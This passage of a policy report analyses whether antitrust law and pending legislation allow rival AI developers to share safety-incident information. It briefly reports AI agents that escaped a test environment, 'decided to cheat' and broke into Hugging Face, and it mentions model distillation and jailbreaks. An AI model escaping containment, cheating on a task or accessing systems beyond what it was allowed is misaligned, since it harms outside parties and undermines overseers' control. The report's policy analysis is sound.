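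The report also has to reach the rival, and under the California and New York laws it does not. In the game, both developers would then lose by reporting, and neither would gain the 5. The loss should be less than 3 if the report is confidential, and the public may still gain a lot. But a duty to report makes the developers themselves better off only if the agency passes on what it learns, as NASA does when it sends an alert.

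Developers also deal with the same rivals year after year, which the table leaves out. If B stops sharing with anyone who has held back, A can gain 5 once by staying silent, while three rounds of mutual sharing bring it 6. This gives A a reason to share, but only if B can tell when A is holding back, which is hard because a developer that hides its failures looks the same from the outside as one that had none.

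### Two models from computer security

Economists studied this problem when the ISACs were new. In *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003) modeled companies that share what they know about protecting their computers. Sharing lets each company reach a given level of security for less money, so all of them can be better off. But each also spends less on its own security, and without an added incentive, each tries to use the others' knowledge while giving nothing back.

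Gal-Or and Ghose (2005) were more hopeful in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*. They modeled two companies that compete on price and attract customers with better security. In their model, sharing information and spending on security reinforce each other, and sharing is worth more when the companies sell close substitutes. On that reasoning, AI developers should be good candidates for sharing, because their chatbots and coding agents compete directly.

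The free-riding in the first model carries over readily to AI, but other assumptions fit badly. Both models concern companies that defend themselves against outside attackers, so a company that neglects security suffers for it. In July, however, a developer's own product broke into Hugging Face. If developers spent less on safety because they could rely on one another's information, part of the added risk would fall on people outside the exchange.

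Gal-Or and Ghose's argument also depends on customers noticing better security and paying for it. A business choosing between two coding agents can compare their prices and their work, but it can hardly tell which one is more likely to escape from a test environment. A full account of how an agent escaped also reveals more than the weakness. It shows how capable the agent is and how the company tests it, which a rival would like to know for ordinary commercial reasons.

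### Comparing the game with the record

The AI Incident Database has invited companies to contribute since its early years, but its founder now thinks the effort is probably at an impasse. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, blames legal risk. A plaintiff has to prove harm, and a company that catalogs the harms its product has done creates evidence that can be used against it. Many companies instead collect complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes but aren't called incidents.

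In the game's terms, McGregor is explaining why companies stand to lose a lot by sharing. He knows these companies well and has had many conversations with people who are building on the database. But his account can't show how much of the companies' reluctance is legal fear and how much is free-riding. The database is open to everyone, so a company that contributes nothing can still read all of it. The game would therefore predict few contributions even if nobody ever sued.

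The published cases are harder to reconcile with the game. OpenAI and Anthropic described their own failures publicly and received nothing formal in exchange. Perhaps they valued safety for its own sake, which the payoffs leave out. They may also have benefited from disclosing, by getting credit for candor or telling the story before a journalist did. The second explanation fits the timing, since the cases came out in a year when attorneys general and Congress were already asking questions. It also suggests that disclosure could become rarer when that attention fades.

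Distillation also differs from the game because a developer that warns its rival helps itself. If a Chinese company copies an OpenAI model, the copy competes with Anthropic's products too. Suppose Anthropic gains 4 from stopping the copier and loses 3 by sending a warning. It still gains 1 overall, even if OpenAI never sends a warning back. Free-riding can't explain why the Forum's members had not even discussed countermeasures by June, so Meserole's explanation, antitrust fear, is more convincing here than it would be for a developer's own failures. Legal protection might quickly increase sharing about distillation but do little to make a developer tell its rivals that an agent had escaped.

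## Whether antitrust law forbids sharing safety information

US antitrust law allows rival developers to tell each other about most attacks, software flaws and accidents, but it is much stricter about what they may agree to do in response. A lawyer approving a conversation beforehand can't always tell whether it will lead to an agreement, so the law may discourage exchanges that a court would allow.

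### Section 1 and its two tests

Section 1 of the Sherman Act (1890) prohibits every contract or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". A plaintiff must prove an agreement, which need not be written. A developer does not enter into an agreement by delaying a model on its own initiative or by publishing an account of a failure.

Read literally, Section 1 would ban most business contracts, so courts ask whether a restraint is unreasonable. Under the per se rule, they condemn certain agreements between competitors, such as fixing prices, dividing up customers or limiting output, without examining the effects or accepting good intentions as a defense. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing how much they harm competition against how much they help it. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, notes that most US antitrust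 cases fall under the rule of reason.

The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can all sue under antitrust law. Private plaintiffs bring most of the cases, and those who win receive three times their losses. If an agreement between developers cost 10 million subscribers $1 a month for a year, the loss would be $120 million and the award $360 million. Any one developer could have to pay all of it, because antitrust defendants have no right to make the others contribute.

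### How courts treat exchanges of information

The defendants in United States v. Container Corporation (1969) were 18 companies that made about 90% of the cardboard boxes shipped from plants in the Southeast. When one of them asked a rival what it had last charged or quoted a particular customer, the rival usually answered, expecting the same favor in return. The companies had not agreed on what to charge, but the Supreme Court still found an antitrust violation, because a few sellers of nearly identical boxes were competing on price and the exchange tended to keep prices stable.

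Nine years later, in United States v. United States Gypsum, the Court considered makers of plasterboard who had phoned each other to check the prices they were offering customers. It said that such exchanges are not illegal per se and can make a market more competitive, and that courts should look at the industry's structure and the nature of the information.

In Todd v. Exxon (2001), an employee accused 14 oil companies of holding down pay by regularly exchanging detailed salary data. A federal appeals court allowed the suit to proceed. It was more suspicious of data that was current rather than old, specific rather than averaged, and kept among the companies rather than published.

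The structure of the AI industry counts against the developers because it is far more concentrated than the box industry was. Three providers' models account for over 80% of agent deployments. The nature of the information mostly counts in the developers' favor, since an account of how an agent escaped from a test contains no prices. But such an account might mention that the fix will ship with the next model in March, and release dates are competitively sensitive.

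### Why safety can fail as a defense

In the 1970s the National Society of Professional Engineers barred its members from discussing fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The Society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, dangerous work. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this defense as "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act" (quoted in Felstead 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). Under the rule of reason, courts count only benefits to competition. The engineers could not win by proving that competition was dangerous, because Congress had already decided in favor of it.

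Felstead sees some merit in the argument that frontier AI is different because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people outside any transaction. But the engineers could have said much the same about a bridge, which can collapse on people who had no part in hiring them. The scale of the danger is a better distinction, though the 1978 opinion gives a judge little basis for using it. One antitrust expert consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thought the decision arguably prevents agencies and courts from balancing safety against competition at all. The same expert worried that accepting safety as an excuse would allow many other social goals to be used as excuses too.

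The engineers needed a defense because they had restricted competition. Two developers that exchange the details of a software flaw have not restricted competition, so they may never need a defense. If a plaintiff showed harm to competition, the developers could answer that the exchange gave customers better products, a benefit a court can consider.

### The European rule

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and "concerted practices" that have the object or effect of restricting competition. A concerted practice can involve much less than an agreement. In a 2009 case about five Dutch mobile phone operators, the EU's highest court held that a single meeting could be enough. It also presumed that companies that stay in the market use what they hear from a competitor. A developer could therefore risk breaking the law just by listening to a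 rival's release plans without objecting.

Article 101 also expressly exempts agreements that promote technical progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict competition no more than necessary and leave enough of it in place. An exchange about software flaws could probably meet these conditions. But meetings between engineers can still break antitrust law. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had used technical meetings to agree not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the cartel.

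European fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide revenue. Victims can sue for their losses, but not for three times their losses.

### Six exchanges, from safest to riskiest

An attack signature is a pattern that identifies a known attack, such as a network address or the hash of a malicious prompt. Developers can share signatures with very little antitrust risk because they reveal almost nothing about the sender's business. The risk would rise if the sender included the attacked customer's name, spending and contract terms.

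**A vulnerability common to several models** is nearly as safe to share. Developers may also need to keep the flaw secret until they have repaired it, and a court would probably accept a short agreement to do that. The court would be much less tolerant of an agreement that nobody would release a repair before the slowest company was ready, because the companies would then have stopped competing on security. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of a similar agreement not to compete in developing and installing pollution controls. The carmakers settled without admitting it.

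**The root cause of an incident** takes more care to share. If OpenAI had told Anthropic how its warning of late May got lost inside the company, it would have revealed nothing about prices or products. A full technical account, however, might show how capable an unreleased agent was and how much computing power went into testing it. Under the factors from Todd v. Exxon, sharing carries less legal risk when the information is old, averaged and public, but an engineer wants it fresh, specific and confidential. The developer can resolve most of this conflict by removing commercial details and keeping the technical ones. Sending the account to a security engineer rather than a product manager also lowers the risk, since the engineer has less use for a rival's plans.

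**Test results for an unreleased model** show a rival what is coming and how good it is. A company that learns its competitor is far behind can raise prices or delay its own next release. Courts would still apply the rule of reason unless the exchange was part of an agreement on prices or timing, but the developers would need a good explanation for it. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only public ones. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that fear of regulators may be the reason, though a company also has obvious commercial reasons to keep an unfinished product from its main rival. Developers could lower the antitrust risk by giving the results to an outside tester, who would tell the others only about dangerous abilities, not general performance or release dates.

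Sharing a list of customers to refuse could be lawful if each company decides for itself whether to refuse them, but an agreement to refuse them could be close to illegal per se. In 1925 the Supreme Court allowed cement makers to warn each other about contractors who were abusing fixed-price contracts to obtain extra cement. Each company decided for itself what to do with the warning. In 1941 the Court condemned an agreement among dress designers to stop selling to shops that stocked copies of their designs. It added that the agreement would have been unlawful even if the copying were also illegal.

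The dress designers' case is a worrying precedent for joint action against adversarial distillation. OpenAI can probably lawfully tell Google which accounts appear to be copying its models, but an agreement between the two companies to ban those accounts would be much more like what the dress designers did. Their legal position would be weaker still if the list included an American startup that competed with them, or if a wrongly listed customer had no way to appeal.

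**An agreement to delay a release** is the riskiest of the six, because it limits what competitors sell. Felstead (2025) considers four ways of pausing development after a model shows dangerous abilities:

- If each developer pauses on its own because of public pressure, there is no agreement and little risk.
- If the developers sign a contract to pause together, a court may condemn it per se.
- If each signs separately with the same outside auditor, who tells all of them to stop when one model fails a test, they have a better argument for the rule of reason. But one company's failed test still holds back another company's product.
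- If a law requires the pause, a developer that obeys it does not violate antitrust law.

Felstead later pointed out that a pause works only with commitments, notification, checks and consequences for cheating, and that these same features help a plaintiff prove an agreement.

### The lawsuit over a slowdown

A court in California may soon have to decide what counts as such an agreement. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind responded in agreement the same day, according to the complaint described in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). Six days later, four paying users of the companies' chatbots sued all four, arguing that slower progress would make their subscriptions less valuable.

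Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint relies only on public statements and press reports, with no internal documents or confidential witnesses. It also does not allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake. The plaintiffs argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. This is essentially the rule from the engineers' case.

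The companies can argue that they could welcome an idea without agreeing to carry it out. Under Bell Atlantic v. Twombly, a 2007 Supreme Court decision, a complaint must contain facts that suggest an actual agreement, and companies can behave alike without making one. But the plaintiffs also rely on the statement by OpenAI's policy chief that the company was already working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety. In November the judge refused to separate SpaceXAI from the case, according to *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026). That ruling does not decide whether the companies broke the law.

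The suit challenges an alleged slowdown, not the exchange of incident reports. It could still make companies more cautious about exchanging them, because a record of frequent private meetings on safety might help a future plaintiff argue that the companies had also agreed on something else.

### Does the law deter useful sharing?

Supporters of new legislation say that fear of antitrust law keeps companies from sharing useful safety information. For that to be true, company lawyers must see an antitrust risk, their concern must stop companies from sharing, and the companies must otherwise have been willing to share.

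There is good evidence that AI developers' lawyers see an antitrust risk in sharing safety information. The Frontier Model Forum's director asked Congress in June for clear guidance on which security information companies may share under antitrust and export control law (*Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). In a 2024 submission to the Commerce Department, Anthropic had asked for guidance on safety coordination. Just Security reports that employees of leading developers, speaking off the record, often cite their lawyers' concerns as a central reason for not collaborating more. Legal review is also slow enough to put off busy researchers, and startups have fewer lawyers to do it.

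The September lawsuit gave those lawyers another reason to worry. Amodei's essay had said the government would need to issue a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. Two days later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that his company did not think it had to wait for an exemption to begin work. The plaintiffs cite the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and the decision to go ahead without one as proof of intent.

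Current and former antitrust officials, whose remarks Mondaq collects, have been less worried about the law. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law could accommodate coordination on safety and offered to meet with any developer that had a concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said that legitimate collaboration on safety and security needs no exemption "because the antitrust laws don't prohibit that kind of work". Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, argued that existing law was enough to deal with dangerous products. Her point was mainly that AI companies have no exemption from the law, so it is weaker support for the view that antitrust law allows them to share safety information.

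Kanter is probably right about attack signatures and shared vulnerabilities. But a company's lawyer also has to consider the cost of spending several years defending a lawful exchange. Kanter and Khan no longer enforce the law, and Woodward cannot stop a state or a private plaintiff from suing.

The evidence that this risk stops exchanges is mixed. According to Meserole, the Forum's members had discussed identifying distillation only cautiously and had not discussed countering it. Fear of the law is a believable explanation here, because the legal treatment changes at roughly the same point. Identifying a copier requires an exchange of information, whereas countering one may require a joint refusal to sell.

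Developers have gone ahead with other exchanges, including sharing information to detect copying, which Bloomberg Law reported in April. OpenAI also saw no need for a waiver for its safety work with Anthropic and Google. OpenAI has an interest in describing its own conduct as lawful, so its view is weak evidence of what the law allows, but it shows the company was willing to proceed. Antitrust law has apparently narrowed and slowed the developers' discussions without stopping them.

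It is much less clear that developers would describe their own failures to rivals if the legal risk disappeared. How they treat people who are not competitors offers some evidence, because antitrust law does not prevent a company from publishing an incident on its own or telling a government about it. Yet OpenAI published most of its known cases from May and June months later, and the Australian government did not hear about the June breach of its Medicare portal until September. Investigations take time, and OpenAI may not have known about every case at once, but antitrust law does not explain any of the delay.

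Commercial rivalry explains more of the reluctance to share safety information than antitrust law does. In April the AI policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) told a Senate committee that concerns about intellectual property must not become an excuse for withholding information that would help governments and the public reduce risks. In July the leading laboratories signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. That statement was about speed, but the same pressure discourages a company from having its best engineers write up a failure for a competitor. The Just Security article, which favors new legislation, also concedes that competition and personal rivalries may limit cooperation.

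Fear of antitrust law therefore seems to explain why developers have not acted together against copiers, but it does little to explain why they don't share information about their own accidents. Most of the evidence for a stronger effect comes from companies and their advisers. Their statements cannot settle the question, because an antitrust exemption would be useful to the companies whatever their real reasons for not sharing.

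### Safety groups that leave out smaller rivals

Antitrust law also protects companies that a group excludes. In April 2026 Anthropic said that its Claude Mythos Preview model was too dangerous to release publicly. It instead gave the model to Project Glasswing, a consortium of more than 40 companies, to use only for finding and fixing security flaws. In an article for ProMarket, an online publication about competition policy, Singh argues that the arrangement could violate Section 1.

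Google was in the consortium and could use the model to secure its browser before smaller browser makers had access. The consortium also included CrowdStrike, a large security company, but no smaller security firms. OpenAI and Meta were not members either. Singh writes that a court could treat the arrangement as a concerted refusal to deal, which is an agreement among companies not to do business with someone. The members also share technical information and best practices, and Singh fears that these could become industry standards that keep newcomers out.

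The argument is strongest against the members' exchanges with one another, which clearly involve several companies acting together. It is weaker against the choice of members. Anthropic may generally choose its own customers, so a plaintiff would have to show that the members had agreed with Anthropic to keep others out. Anthropic also had a plausible security reason for keeping the group small, because each additional user might leak or misuse the model. Singh's concern is still reasonable, because it was unclear how Anthropic decided who counted as critical infrastructure.

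A closed group for sharing incident reports could raise antitrust problems by excluding competitors. In Associated Press v. United States (1945), the Supreme Court struck down rules that stopped a newspaper cooperative's members from selling news to outsiders and let them obstruct competitors who wanted to join. Papers could survive without the cooperative's news but were at a disadvantage. Similarly, a startup outside the Frontier Model Forum might sell a less secure model because it hadn't heard about a jailbreak that all six members had fixed. In September, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson raised a related worry when he said the AI companies' requests for an exemption sounded like "moat digging", or trying to keep new competitors out.

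Publishing the membership criteria and sending the most important warnings to nonmembers would both reduce this risk. They would also increase the number of people who could leak a flaw before it is repaired. That is a good reason to keep a warning within a small group for a few days or weeks, but only until the repair is available.

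## Antitrust exemptions, safe harbors and official guidance

Before approving an exchange of information between rival developers, a lawyer wants assurance that nobody will sue over it. Federal agencies can announce which exchanges they won't challenge, but only Congress can block suits by private plaintiffs, who bring most antitrust cases. Congress did so in 2015 for exchanges of information about cyberattacks. A July 2026 bill would do something similar for AI risks. It would also let rivals agree to delay their models, which goes much further than protecting incident reports.

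| Instrument | Whom it binds | How fast it works | Effect on private lawsuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors | Nobody; they described how federal agencies would enforce the law | At once, until the agencies withdrew them in December 2024 | None |
| 2014 statement on sharing cybersecurity information | Nobody; it gives the federal agencies' view | At once | None |
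| Justice Department business review letter on one planned project | Nobody; it gives the department's present intentions | Often months | None |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Courts | After a written agreement and a notice to the government | Allows them, but under the rule of reason and for single damages |
| Section 708 of the Defense Production Act | Courts | Slowly; needs the president and the attorney general | Gives companies a defense |
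| The 2015 Act | Courts and government agencies | At once, while the Act is in force | Blocks them for protected sharing |
| Schiff–Banks bill (not yet law) | Courts | At once for information; after a notice for delays | Gives companies a defense that they must prove |

### What the agencies can promise

The Justice Department and FTC's 2000 guidelines contained "safety zones", in which the agencies would normally not challenge a joint project. The general zone covered companies whose combined market share was no more than 20%, so the leading AI developers would have been far outside it. A second zone covered joint research if at least three independent rivals could do comparable work. Two of the six frontier developers might have qualified, because four others would remain.

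The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 without replacing them. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, was one of two commissioners who voted against the withdrawal. The agencies have since asked the public what a replacement should contain. Just Security lists several respondents, including the research organization RAND, that urged the agencies to cover AI security.

The better model for AI is the two agencies' April 2014 statement on sharing information about cyber threats. The agencies had found that some companies were reluctant to share this information because their lawyers had warned them about antitrust, and responded that they did not consider antitrust law a roadblock to legitimate sharing of this kind. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, the statement concerned technical information such as threat signatures and defensive measures, not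 prices, customers or strategic plans. A similar statement about AI could easily cover jailbreaks and the technical causes of incidents. The pace of development and the timing of releases would be harder to cover, and the 2014 statement offers little help with them.

Stanley Woodward of the Justice Department alluded to the 2014 statement when he offered to meet with AI developers, and the department was reportedly considering new guidance. The agencies could issue guidance without Congress, but it would not stop customers or states from suing.

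A developer with a specific plan can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department says whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. In October 2014 it gave a favorable answer to CyberPoint, a security firm that wanted to run a platform on which companies could share threat and incident data. An intermediary for AI incident reports could request a similar letter. Because the process can take months, it would suit a permanent exchange with fixed rules but wouldn't help an engineer who has just discovered that a rival's agents may be escaping through the same flaw as their own company's. The FTC's advisory opinions are also too slow for urgent warnings.

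### Two older statutes

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act does limit private lawsuits. Companies that form a joint research or production venture can notify the government, which publishes a notice. Courts must then judge the venture under the rule of reason, and a plaintiff who wins recovers only the actual loss. In the earlier example of 10 million overcharged subscribers, the award would fall from $360 million to $120 million.

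This suits a jointly funded laboratory better than a phone call about an escaped agent. Just Security argues that formal contracts are often impractical for fast-moving safety research, so the notification process will generally be unavailable. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, also describes the statute as only partial protection. Still, the Frontier Model Forum's members already have a written agreement. A standing testing program under such an agreement looks like a plausible candidate for notification, and developers would not need to exchange most reports within hours.

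Section 708 of the Defense Production Act offers stronger protection but sets more conditions. The president or a delegate initiates a voluntary agreement among competitors. The attorney general, after consulting the FTC's chair, must then find that the agreement is necessary for national defense and that a less restrictive arrangement would not be enough. According to a primer in Mondaq, the government must ordinarily publish the agreement and hold its meetings in public, although it can close them for reasons of national defense or confidentiality. A participant that follows the agreement and does not purposely violate antitrust law has a defense in court. No published decision has tested the limits of that defense.

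President Trump has authorized such agreements twice in his second term, for nuclear fuel and, in June 2026, for munitions. Munitions makers can now share information about their supply chains and plan together for shortages. A similar agreement could protect AI developers that share information about threats to national security, and it would not require a new law. An agreement covering incidents such as wrong refunds would be harder to justify. Developers would also have to accept the government as a sponsor and supervisor, which they may not want.

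### What the 2015 Act protects

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects two kinds of information. A *cyber threat indicator* describes a threat, such as a software vulnerability, a method of getting past a security control, or the harm an attack has caused. A *defensive measure* detects or counters a threat. Companies may share either kind with each other or with the government for a cybersecurity purpose, but they must first remove any personal information they know to be unrelated to the threat.

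The Act then provides several protections:

- **Antitrust.** Companies do not violate antitrust law by exchanging indicators and defensive measures, or by helping each other prevent, investigate or mitigate a threat. This covers state antitrust laws too, as far as they are consistent with federal law.
- **Liability.** Courts must promptly dismiss suits over sharing that followed the Act's rules. Companies generally have to use a designated channel when they share with the federal government.
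- **Public records.** Federal and state agencies must withhold the information from people who request government records.
- **Use limit.** Agencies may not use the information to regulate the sender's lawful activities, including through enforcement actions. They may use it to investigate certain serious crimes.

Just Security says the Act doesn't cover the present risks from AI because it deals with traditional cybersecurity. That is true of a model that helps someone design a pathogen. The July attack is a mixed case because, for Hugging Face, it was an ordinary break-in. The flaws in JFrog's software, the methods the agents used to get in and the data they reached would probably count as threat indicators. An explanation of why the agents decided to cheat, or of how OpenAI lost track of its own warning in May, probably would not. The Act therefore protects most of the information that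 would help another company block the same attack, but much less of the information that would help another developer avoid causing one.

### Whether the 2015 Act increased sharing

Nobody has shown that legal protection increased sharing. The Department of Homeland Security runs a free service, Automated Indicator Sharing, through which companies and agencies automatically exchange indicators of cyber threats. In September 2024 the department's inspector general reported that the number of indicators shared through the service had fallen by 93% between 2020 and 2022, and that participation was at its lowest since 2017. Legal protection was not enough to prevent this decline.

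But the service is a poor measure of the whole law, because companies also share through their industries' ISACs, by email and through commercial products, where the antitrust protection matters most. Staff attributed much of the service's decline to one large contributor that had stopped sending indicators, which has little to do with antitrust. A fair test would compare private exchanges with and without the Act, but nobody has the records to do that.

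The Act's supporters mostly offer testimony. Thirty-five business associations told congressional leaders in November that the speed of sharing depends on the legal certainty the Act provides, MeriTalk reported. Experts consulted by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, also want a long-term renewal, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). Both groups know how companies behave, but the associations' members would benefit from the protection even if it didn't change their behavior. Just Security, which also supports the Act, argues more modestly that it made the limits of antitrust law much clearer, though it may not have changed them.

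### An expiry date of December 11

Congress set the Act to expire after ten years, on September 30, 2025. It lapsed during that fall's government shutdown, and again before Congress extended it through September 2026. A stopgap funding bill then moved the expiration date to December 11 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). In *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December* (The IT Nerd, 2026), a security company's policy chief calls such short renewals counterproductive.

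Information that companies shared while the Act was in force stays protected after it expires, so the lapses mainly harm future sharing. A company deciding whether to build a permanent exchange has to consider that the protection might disappear in a few weeks.

The House's version of the annual defense bill would extend the 2015 Act through 2035. On December 3, Senate Majority Leader John Thune took the first procedural step toward a large package that would fund the government and might include the defense bill, according to Richman's *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* (2026). Thune wanted to publish the text that weekend. Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026) reported that the two parties were still divided over the war with Iran and that some lawmakers feared the defense bill would fail for the first time in decades. The White House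 had suggested a funding extension through March 31, according to CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown*. Such an extension could include another short renewal of the Act, as the last one did. As of December 5, Congress had passed neither the defense bill nor a funding extension.

### The Schiff–Banks bill, clause by clause

Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat from California, and Jim Banks, a Republican from Indiana, introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI's announcement. Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides sponsored it in the House. The text published by the Office of Senator Schiff covers six risks:

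1. China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, or a company that one of them controls, steals, distills, builds or uses AI in a way that significantly threatens US national security.
2. AI substantially helps someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon.
3. AI disrupts critical infrastructure badly enough to affect security or public health.
4. AI substantially reduces the ability of those responsible for it to monitor, control, contain or shut it down.
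5. AI improves itself or other AI in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the above.
6. AI is vulnerable to unauthorized access that creates a substantial risk of any of the above or that benefits one of the four countries.

The bill covers near misses and hazards because an event needs only the potential for such an outcome to qualify. It leaves out most of the everyday failures that deployers and insurers deal with, such as an agent that miscalculates refunds or a chatbot that gives harmful medical advice.

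Two or more organizations outside the federal government could exchange information or assistance about a covered risk if they acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of protecting against, identifying, evaluating, testing, analyzing, preventing, investigating or mitigating it. The purpose would still count as "exclusive" if an insubstantial part of the action had another purpose. A developer would probably keep its protection after one stray remark about a product launch, but would lose it if launches were a regular agenda item.

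**Internal controls.** A recipient would have to use the information for one of those purposes and have reasonable controls that limit other uses. A developer could, for example, keep a rival's report on its security team's servers, where product managers can't open it. The condition applies to the recipient, so a sender should not lose its protection because the recipient was careless.

The clause on exchanging information would not permit price-fixing, dividing up a market, monopolization, boycotts or exchanges of price or cost information. The 2015 Act has a similar list, but it also includes customer lists and information about future competitive plans. The bill omits those two, perhaps deliberately, since a list of accounts that are copying a model is a kind of customer list, and coordinating a delay requires discussing future plans.

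**Delays.** Organizations could also agree to delay or limit the release, use, development, training or testing of AI, if their sole purpose was to reduce covered risks. They would first have to send the Justice Department a written notice describing the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. They would not need the department's approval. The bill sets no waiting period and no maximum length, so companies could apparently begin a two-year delay the same day they gave notice. The list of forbidden conduct, which includes boycotts, applies only to the clause on exchanging information.

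Developers could use the first clause to tell each other which accounts appear to be copying their models through distillation. If they agreed to ban those accounts, a court might call the agreement a boycott, which the first clause does not permit. They might instead give notice and rely on the second clause, arguing that they were "limiting" the use of AI. The bill does not make clear whether that would work, although its supporters present distillation as a main reason for passing it.

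**Secrecy of notices.** The public could not obtain the notices under federal records law, and the government could use them only to decide whether to seek an injunction and to argue for one. The limit on use would make companies more willing to describe a danger frankly. But read literally, it would stop the Justice Department from warning health officials if a notice showed that a model could help people make a biological weapon.

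Because the exemption is an affirmative defense, the companies would have to show that they probably met its conditions. A plaintiff could often get past the first stage of a case and demand internal documents before a court decided whether the exemption applied. Companies would therefore still face much of the risk of a long lawsuit. The 2015 Act protects companies more because it requires courts to dismiss covered suits promptly.

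**Injunctions.** The attorney general could ask a court to stop conduct that violates antitrust law. The companies would lose their immunity from such an order if they failed to prove their defense, or if the attorney general showed that their conduct would probably increase the covered risks overall. The second ground is sensible because a pause by all the safest developers could make matters worse if a reckless one continued. The court could not stop a sincere delay merely because it cost customers a great deal.

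### Attempts to put it in the defense bill

The bill began as an amendment to the defense bill. Latta offered a version in June, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Latta, 2026), and Schiff and Banks filed one in the Senate on July 13 (Congressional Record, 2026). Those versions gave the executive branch more power than the July 23 bill does. Companies would have had no immunity if the attorney general determined that they were acting in bad faith or were "unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts". Under the July 23 bill, a court decides, based on the companies' evidence or the overall effect on risk. Latta's version also required companies to notify the FTC of any delay and let the FTC seek injunctions, but the July 23 bill includes neither provision.

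The July 23 bill also protects more conduct. The amendments covered exchanges of information for coordinating a delay. The bill covers the agreement itself.

In September, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the defense bill earlier in the year. This probably refers to an understanding among negotiators. The Senate never voted on the amendment Schiff and Banks filed in July, because a motion to begin debating the defense bill failed by 50 votes to 46 the day after they filed it. The House passed its own version of the bill on July 22. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* says the House version would create a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities within the Defense Department, but does not mention an antitrust exemption.

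The separate bill had not advanced beyond introduction by the end of July, according to AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026). As of December 5, the text of the year-end package was not public, and nobody outside the negotiations could say whether it contained the exemption. If Congress does not pass the bill before the new Congress begins on January 3, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

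### OpenAI's report to its rivals

Suppose the bill had been law in August and OpenAI had wanted to give Anthropic and Google a full account of the July attack.

The account would clearly concern a covered risk, because the agents' escape fits the fourth one, a loss of the ability to monitor, control or contain an AI system, and the bill expressly includes testing. The lost warning of late May would also fit, because it helps to explain why OpenAI did not regain control sooner. The bill would therefore protect information that the Frontier Model Forum's agreement leaves out.

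OpenAI would still have to be careful about what else it shared. According to Holland & Knight, about 95% of the agents were running an unreleased research model, and OpenAI paused work on its next model, Astra, after the attack. Rivals would need to know how the unreleased model had behaved, but not how much OpenAI spent on training it, which would be cost information. If OpenAI told them when work on Astra would resume, a plaintiff could argue that the meeting had a second purpose. OpenAI could avoid that argument by leaving the date out or announcing it publicly.

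Anthropic and Google would have to keep the account away from people who could use it to compete. If the three companies agreed not to run such tests until they had all fixed their test environments, that would be an agreement to limit testing, and they would need to notify the Justice Department first. They would not need to give notice of a recommendation that each company could accept or ignore.

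So the bill would protect a carefully written account, but OpenAI could probably have sent the same account lawfully without the bill. The bill would add a statute that OpenAI's lawyers could cite.

### The same report to an insurer

Now suppose that OpenAI sends the account to an insurer, which wants to use it to set a premium.

An insurer is an organization outside the federal government, and the account still concerns a covered risk. It is less clear whether the purpose of sharing it qualifies. Two points support protection. The bill lists "evaluate" and "analyze", and an underwriter does both when assessing a risk. An insurer that studied how the agents escaped and required better containment before offering cover would also help prevent another escape.

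But the insurer evaluates the risk to decide what to charge, which is a commercial purpose and more than an insubstantial part of the exchange. The bill also requires recipients to limit uses other than the listed ones, and an insurer that fed the account into its pricing model would have trouble showing that it had limited them. A court could read "evaluating" broadly enough to include pricing, but the word "exclusive" makes the narrower reading more likely. An insurer would be unwise to rely on the exemption unless Congress added underwriting to the listed uses.

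This gap hardly matters when OpenAI reports privately to its insurer, because the two do not compete and the report raises little antitrust risk. It would matter if an insurer covered several developers and passed details from one to another, or if competing insurers pooled what they had learned in order to price the risk better.

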